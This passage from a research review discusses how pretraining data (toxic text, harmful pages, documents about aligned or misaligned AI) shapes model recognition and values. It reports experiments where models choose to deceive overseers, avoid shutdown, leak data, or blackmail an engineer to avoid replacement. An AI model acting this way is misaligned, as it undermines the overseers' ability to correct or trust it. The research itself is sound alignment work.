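| idiot | 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.51 |
| and | 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| later | 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| apologised | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Ordinary training would raise the probability of "idiot" after "Ann called Bob an". The masked version does not directly change it, and the unlikelihood version lowers it. In all three, the model still reads "idiot" before it predicts "apologised". If Ann had called Bob an expert, she would have had no reason to apologise, so the model can predict "apologised" better if it represents "idiot" as an insult.

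### What SLUNG did to recognition and generation

Wang and colleagues tested the method on about the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo 1B's pretraining. They replaced some of the documents with about 212 million tokens (5% of the total) of Reddit threads that had failed the original corpus's toxicity filter. A classifier rated sentences totaling 34 million tokens as definitely toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 97 million as harmless. The masked version applied to both toxic groups, and the unlikelihood version only to the definitely toxic sentences. Since the labels covered whole sentences, the models had to learn about toxic sentences from the harmless ones that followed.

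The comparison models were the original OLMo, a model trained on all the Reddit text with the ordinary loss, and a model trained only on the harmless sentences in that text. The researchers measured recognition by fitting probes to each model's last layer on 8,000 comments from a public data set and testing them on 2,000 other comments. They measured generation by scoring the models' continuations of 2,000 prompts.

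The original model wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Ordinary training on the Reddit threads improved recognition but made the model's output much more toxic than that of any other model. Both versions of SLUNG improved recognition more than ordinary training did, and their output was far less toxic. The pattern remained after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 150,000 instructions.

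Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, which suggests that toxic content matters, not just the style of a forum. The 4chan experiment lacked this control.

A model recognises toxic text better if it never practises writing it, possibly because the probes used the last layer, whose activations are used to predict the next token. With SLUNG, the activations on toxic sentences don't have to predict more toxic words, so they could hold more information that helps predict the harmless text afterwards. A probe on an earlier layer might find a smaller difference.

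Masking only partly separated recognising toxic text from producing it. As Wang and colleagues increased the amount of toxic text from 20 to 320 million tokens, the masked version's recognition improved, but its output also became slightly more toxic. The unlikelihood version was worse than the masked version at predicting harmless Reddit text. Penalising abusive words evidently also discouraged some of the ordinary language around them.

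### Facts about people the model can't name

A second experiment tested whether SLUNG could teach facts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on sentences about invented authors, such as one whose parents were a counsellor and a professor. They treated only the authors' names as high-risk. They then asked questions that contained the names, and a language model graded the answers.

| Training | Answers containing an invented author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
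|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model often copied names from the questions. The models trained with SLUNG avoided them, usually by writing "he" or "she", and still gave about three-quarters as many fully correct answers as the normally trained model. They learned to use a name as a clue to the facts without learning to write it. The experiment used fine-tuning on a narrow data set, so the suppression might be weaker in a broad pretraining run that also contained the names in ordinary text.

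### Do the results hold in larger models?

No one appears to have directly repeated the 4chan study at a larger scale. The closest experiments used only slightly larger models, trained on more text, and covered unsafe content more broadly. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all the same post-training, including examples of refusals. All the models then refused nearly every harmful request. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one pretrained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8%. Adding unsafe pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the dangers reduced the rate to 33.6%.

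*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when such rewritten text was introduced during pretraining on 600 billion tokens. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was again the least safe. The safest base models were trained on the rewritten text only after the first 20% or 60% of pretraining. But probes separated safe from unsafe text most accurately in the models trained on the rewritten text from the beginning. This is a reason not to use a probe's accuracy to predict how safely a model will behave.

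Other results seem to contradict the idea that a model must read bad text to recognise it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Probes on the filtered models could still distinguish medical words from others, with accuracy only slightly below that of unfiltered models, and the gap closed as the models grew. Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions, and the one that had never seen medical words refused twice as often as the unfiltered one. A model pretrained on data with entire medical documents removed did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

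Rathi and Radford think the tasks differ because a model that has never seen medical words can recognise them by their unfamiliarity. This helps little with toxic text, which mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text. Their filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar, which supports this explanation. Recognising that a text belongs to a missing subject is therefore a much weaker ability than having a concept of that subject, though it may be enough for a refusal.

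Some evidence from models with about 7 billion parameters suggests that the ability to refuse can become separate from the ability to produce harmful text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the parameters behind harmful output raised the share of harmful requests refused from 46% to 96% in an OLMo model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, but lowered it from 33% to 8% in the base model. In this case, post-training seems to have created at least part of the separation.

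None of this shows what 10% toxic text would do to a leading commercial model. Even after filtering, the trillions of tokens used to train a large model will include a great deal of abuse, so adding more may do little to improve its concept of toxicity. A method's success can also depend on model size in unexpected ways. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) confined unsafe behaviour to a specially marked context with some success in a 120-billion-parameter model, but not reliably in related models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters.

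### Why a false claim is harder to contain than an insult

SLUNG needs a label for every token. A classifier can usually detect an insult from the text alone, but labeling most false text requires already knowing the truth about the subject.

Even with perfect labels, masking a false claim would leave its consequences in the text. Suppose a document claims that the heavier of two balls falls faster in a vacuum, then explains that engineers therefore gave the heavier ball a stronger landing pad and an earlier warning light. If the developer masks only the claim, the model still learns to predict the explanation, and the claim helps it do so. The model might learn to rely on the claim without stating it, as the models in the experiment with invented authors learned facts about people they did not name.

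Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, studied a related effect with errors instead of toxic text. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a pretraining corpus and measured damage as the increase in loss on clean text. The replacements were either random or chosen by a small language model to fit the preceding text, but not necessarily what came next. These fluent errors did less damage than random ones when the model being trained only had to predict them, but more when it only had to read them as context.

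Even though the researchers knew exactly where the fluent errors were, models trained with those errors masked did no better than models trained normally on the corrupted text, and one did slightly worse. Adding a signal that marked each wrong token as unreliable, while keeping the ordinary loss, removed about 40% of the damage. Toxic text is masked so that the model can still read an insult and learn from the reactions to it, but most of the harm from a fluent error occurs when the model reads it.

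Steering a model away from toxic text also requires less of the model than steering it away from a false claim, because it can replace an insult with almost any polite sentence. To correct "the heavier ball lands first", it needs to have learned that the balls land together, and it would not have learned that from a corpus of text that confidently asserts Aristotle's view.

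## Choosing pretraining text for values

A developer who wants a model with good values has to decide what to do with the bad moral reasoning in the corpus, such as defences of slavery, advice on manipulating a partner, and essays arguing that a lie does no harm if nobody discovers it. Removing it seems the obvious choice. The case for keeping it has three premises:

1. An agent needs the concept of a wrong to avoid it reliably.
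2. To learn the concept, a model needs examples, including examples of people reasoning badly.
3. Later training can settle which side the model takes.

If a model's concepts can be separated from its conclusions about values, a developer can keep badly argued text in pretraining for the concepts it teaches and correct the conclusions afterwards. But a concept of cruelty only lets a model recognise cruelty, which a skilled torturer can also do. The model's kindness has to come from later training, unless understanding a value itself brings some tendency to act on it.

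No experiment seems to have tested the argument directly. Researchers have varied toxic posts, harmful web pages and accounts of AI systems behaving badly in pretraining data, but apparently nobody has pretrained models with and without bad moral arguments while keeping everything else the same.

### Does avoiding a wrong require understanding it?

A pocket calculator can do so little that it never deceives anyone, even though it has no concept of deception. Language models, however, get requests that no developer anticipated. For example, someone might ask for a letter, made up entirely of true sentences, that will lead an elderly aunt to sign away her house. A rule against false statements doesn't cover this request, so the model has to recognise the deception from the letter's purpose.

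The evidence from pretraining mostly supports this premise. *Safety Pretraining* found that training only on safe text made models less safe. Sam and colleagues found that models refused slightly fewer harmless requests if their training on explanations of harm started early in pretraining. We would expect this if those models were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The premise doesn't justify keeping all harmful text in the pretraining data. A model can understand why poisoning is wrong without knowing how to make a nerve agent, and a developer may well want it not to know.

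### Do the examples have to include bad reasoning?

A model can learn a lot about fraud from trial reports and victims' accounts, none of which argue for it. The better reason to keep arguments for wrongdoing in the pretraining text is that people who do wrong usually justify it. Defenders of slavery, for example, often wrote about duty and protection. A model that had read only condemnations of their arguments might not recognise the same reasoning when someone applies it to another group.

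In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues found some evidence that learning to predict bad text helps. They kept harmful web pages in the corpus and had another model insert a short comment into each one, written in the first person by an assistant with the intended values. They also added comments to an equal amount of harmless text. In one variant, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict the comments but not the harmful pages. On a test of choosing responses that fitted the intended values, this model did little better than one trained without comments.

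This contrasts with SLUNG, where masking toxic sentences improved recognition of toxicity. The tests differed, and recognising an insult is easier than choosing the right response to a dilemma. Neither study used moral arguments, so the premise remains plausible but untested.

### Accounts of AI behaving well and badly

*Alignment Pretraining* is the most thorough pretraining experiment on text about values. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about dangerous AI makes it behave dangerously. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens of longer and more carefully chosen text.

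The test had 4,174 questions, in each of which an AI must choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its overseers or avoiding shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

The researchers compared four corpora. One was unfiltered. For another, they used a list of terms to remove most text about AI, from technical articles to stories about HAL 9000. This removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining ones. The other two were unfiltered but included about 1% invented documents, in which AIs chose the misaligned action in one corpus and the aligned action in the other. These included news stories, research papers and film summaries. Language models wrote roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for each of 2,671 questions. The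 other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether the effect spread to situations the documents did not cover.

All the models then had the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, and includes two models that received the invented documents only in midtraining. The last two columns show results for prompts that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

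| Text about AI | Base model | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
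| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 14% | 13% |

Removing text about AI made the base model choose fewer misaligned actions, but adding accounts of aligned AI reduced them much more. Doing both lowered the base model's rate of misaligned actions further, from 9% to 4%, but made little difference after post-training.

The filter removed text about AI, but the model could still learn about lying and betrayal from text about people. It mainly lost a reason to expect such behaviour from an AI. The filter's success is therefore consistent with the idea that a model needs the concept of a wrong to avoid it. On personality tests, the filtered base model's answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's, which made it look more malicious. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of how an AI should behave.

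In many of the accounts of aligned AI, the AI also considered the misaligned action, and the text explained why it chose otherwise. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the good examples from the effect of the explanations, and it doesn't show that a model can learn good values without reading about bad choices.

The added text reduced capability somewhat. Across seven tests, the average score after post-training was 49% for the unfiltered model, 45% for the one given accounts of aligned AI throughout, and 47% for the one given them in midtraining. The largest losses were in school science (85 to 74%) and physical common sense (66 to 55%). The researchers trained only one model on each corpus, so part of the difference could be chance.

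### Does knowing a value bring a tendency to act on it?

The accounts of aligned and misaligned AI dealt with the same choices, so both could teach the same concepts, but the base models behaved very differently. The AI's choices in the text changed their behaviour, and the researchers then asked the models to answer as an AI. If a model tracks who is speaking, text about an AI's choices is relevant to how it answers in that role. A slaveholder's essay is much less relevant.

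Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested more directly whether learning about a value is enough. A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer thinks a model should behave. The researchers trained pretrained models on invented documents discussing such a specification, then fine-tuned them on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. They tested each model as a company's email agent that discovered it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this, for instance by leaking confidential data. The two kinds of training together reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another, much larger reductions than either kind achieved alone.

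The documents also determined what the models learned from the demonstrations. In a second experiment, the researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents described the preferred cheeses as affordable, and the other's described them as American. The researchers then used the same demonstration conversations to train both copies to prefer cream cheese to Brie, among other choices. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

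Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a larger effect from documents. After ordinary pretraining, they trained Anthropic's Claude models on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. With this training, a model blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown 19% of the time, down from 65%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The only later fine-tuning was on a small set of general conversations.

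Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that knowing the values went with acting on them. But the models had read different amounts of text, and reading more could have improved both recall and behavior. The models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, so they had learned some of Claude's values as facts about someone else.

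Demonstrations also worked better when they included reasons. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the test, misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning.

Knowing a value therefore seems to do little to make a model act on it unless something connects the value to the character the model plays. This supports keeping bad moral reasoning in the pretraining text, since a model can understand it without becoming bad, but it also means that understanding good moral reasoning may not be enough to make a model good.

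### How far later training can settle the matter

The clearest support for correcting a model later comes from the model trained on accounts of misaligned AI throughout pretraining. It made misaligned choices more often than the unfiltered model before post-training, but less often afterward (21% against 34%). This resembles the 4chan result, in which training on toxic text made a model easier to detoxify. But when the accounts were added only in midtraining, the model made misaligned choices 42% of the time after post-training, more often than the unfiltered model, even though it was trained on only about a tenth as many accounts as the first model.

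Bad text may therefore be easier to correct when it comes early. However, the model trained on the accounts throughout had already begun to choose fewer misaligned actions early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on them. Tice and colleagues can't explain this, and with only one run they can't tell whether it would happen again.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on 340 million tokens of accounts of either aligned or misaligned AI, then trained it to reason, without safety training. On the original questions, the models differed in the expected direction, but by less than before. In more realistic conversations, accounts of misaligned AI worked about as well as accounts of aligned AI, and when the models acted as agents,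 neither kind had a significant overall effect. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may draw a model's attention to possible failures, so that it learns good behaviour faster. The results support the view that later training can determine how a model behaves, but they also make the fall from 45% to 9% a weaker guide to practice.

Other results suggest that some values need to be introduced early. Minder and colleagues pretrained models with 3 billion parameters, adding the assistant's comments either throughout or only in midtraining. In moral dilemmas, models with comments throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest. Models with late comments or none favoured learning and creativity, though all the models had the same post-training. Late comments worked at least as well as comments throughout for resisting attempts to extract harmful answers. A habit of refusal may therefore be easier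 to add late than a change in priorities.

Later training can also undo good values. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that reinforcement learning that rewarded rule-breaking overrode much of a model's trained character, and that the model often argued that its rules didn't apply. Even harmless training can weaken values. The models of Minder and colleagues lost some of theirs after fine-tuning on chemistry lessons, but mixing in safety examples equal to 5% of the lessons restored most of what was lost. The premise is right that later training has a strong influence, but that influence doesn't guarantee that the model ends up with good values.

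### Removing, rewriting, tagging and adding

A developer can do four things about bad moral text, and can combine them.

| Choice | What the model reads | Evidence in favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing | None of the bad text | Less toxic output by default | Worse at recognising toxicity; safety less robust |
| Rewriting | The subject, with an explanation of the harm | Fewer harmful answers after later fine-tuning | Loses the original arguments; may add errors |
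| Tagging | All of it, with a marker | Large drop in toxicity in small models | Has to stay in use |
| Adding | All of it, plus good examples | Far fewer misaligned choices | May not carry over to realistic tasks |

Removing text is still common. For instance, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data from a pretraining corpus. Removal makes most sense when the text itself is dangerous, as with weapon recipes, or violates someone's privacy, and less sense for arguments the model will have to recognise.

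Rewriting a text keeps its subject but changes its voice. In *Safety Pretraining*, a language model turned a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth into a conversation between a child and a parent about racism. The child describes people hanging from trees, a detail that wasn't in the original. Rewriting can therefore remove a moral problem but introduce a factual mistake. It may also hide how the wrongdoers justified themselves, which a model needs to learn in order to recognise similar justifications.

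The researchers then added conversations in which an assistant refused harmful requests, followed by articles explaining the ethics of such cases. After fine-tuning on mathematics, compliance with harmful requests fell from 33.6% to 25.1% with the refusals, and to 20.0% when the articles were added. As in the work on Claude, explaining the reasons helped more than showing the right behaviour alone, although each step also added more safety text.

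Tagging keeps the original words. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put one of two markers before each sentence, depending on whether a classifier rated it acceptable or toxic. They trained small, 124-million-parameter models to predict all the text. When they prompted the models with the marker for acceptable text, their output's average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Tagging also gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than filtering did.

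Tags can also help steer a model away from harmful text as it writes. In *Safety Pretraining*, the developers scattered a warning marker through harmful pages. When the finished model wrote text, software generated several continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the marker. With this method, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics, compared with about 30% if it had learned the marker only in post-training. Sam and colleagues found that the method worked best when the markers were present from the start of pretraining. The model loses this protection when it is run without the software.

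Adding good examples is the simplest choice, because the developer doesn't have to find every bad page. But the kind of example matters. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and it worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes choices. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories, but their stories narrated the character's reasons and inner life, and their models were more capable, so it isn't clear what made the difference.

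### Factual error and moral error

A developer can check a model's physics without relying on its training text, because two balls dropped together in a vacuum land together whatever the corpus contains. A false law of motion will also conflict with other facts in the corpus, such as measurements of pendulums.

No instrument can test a moral claim the way a vacuum chamber can test a physical one, and philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist at all. People test moral views by arguing, looking for inconsistencies and listening to those affected. A language model in pretraining encounters all of this only as text, so the corpus may be its only check on moral claims.

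Facts can refute parts of a moral argument. Some defenders of slavery, for example, made the false factual claim that enslaved people were content. But a defender who admits that enslaved people suffered and says their suffering doesn't matter has made no factual mistake. The reply has to come from other moral writing, such as the narratives of people who escaped slavery, or the argument that the defender would never accept the same treatment.

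If every author in a corpus accepted slavery, a model trained on it would probably produce text endorsing slavery, just as a model trained only on phlogiston texts would probably produce text endorsing phlogiston. Chemists could eventually discover from their own experiments that phlogiston was a mistake, but the proslavery corpus might describe the suffering accurately and still contain nothing that would lead the model to predict an abolitionist's conclusion. The model could have a sound concept of cruelty and fail to apply it to enslaved people. The errors also wouldn't cancel out, because an ideology is more like a consistent false rule than a set of random mistakes.

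Dissent is therefore especially valuable in a corpus of moral writing, but it is easy to lose. A filter that treats unusual moral views as errors would have removed the writings of the early abolitionists. The same reasoning suggests keeping bad arguments together with the replies to them, because a model trained on only the argument or only the reply has less basis for judging either.

Evaluation has the same problem. Minder and colleagues measured how well their models followed a constitution the researchers had chosen. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the questions and the aligned and misaligned answers. A high score on either test shows that training moved the model towards the values of whoever wrote the test. Neither test, nor a larger experiment of the same kind, could show whether those values are right.

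### Who decides which moral views are errors?

One argument for letting developers decide is that they can't avoid deciding. If they leave the corpus alone, the people who post most have the most influence on the model's values. Another is that the company is responsible for what its product does. Publishing a document at least lets outsiders see what the company is aiming for and object to it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's intentions for Claude in detail and thank external reviewers for their contributions.

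The argument against choosing text this way is that a few people would be choosing values for many others, including on questions where reasonable people disagree. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model to show compassion for animals using 3,000 invented documents. The model scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for instruction-tuning, although later unrelated training weakened the effect. Some people would welcome this value in an assistant, while a livestock farmer might see it as taking sides. The same method would work for other values, and users might not notice. For example, someone who inspected only the conversations about cheese could not know that one of the models would come to favour America.

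Some of the choices may not be deliberate. In *Safety Pretraining*, GPT-4o-mini rated the pages used to train the safety classifier, and a Llama model wrote the explanations of harm. Those models' moral assumptions entered the new corpus without anyone having to state them.

Developers can rely on the authority of existing documents when choosing values. *Living constitutions* (2026), a paper on participatory alignment, notes that Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its Sparrow chatbot. This let Anthropic justify its sources instead of each rule, though it still chose which parts to use. The 2026 version relies more on broad values such as wisdom and virtue, and mostly leaves them undefined.

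The people affected could instead help write the document. This would make the choice more legitimate but not necessarily correct, because a vote among the free citizens of a slave-owning society could have endorsed slavery. A developer who worries about a majority's mistakes has a reason to keep minority views in the corpus, whoever writes the constitution.

It may help to treat settled and disputed questions differently. Few people would object if a developer added an explanation to a page that celebrates a lynching. Adding one to essays for or against eating meat would build one side's verdict into the pretraining data. A developer could instead label each essay with the position it argues for, without saying whether it is right, and state any verdict in a public document used in later training. Revising that document would cost much less than pretraining a new model. Even the small models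 in *Alignment Pretraining* cost about $35,000 each to train from scratch, and commercial models cost far more. If the developer had deleted one side's essays and later decided that side was right, the model might lack the concepts needed to understand the correction.
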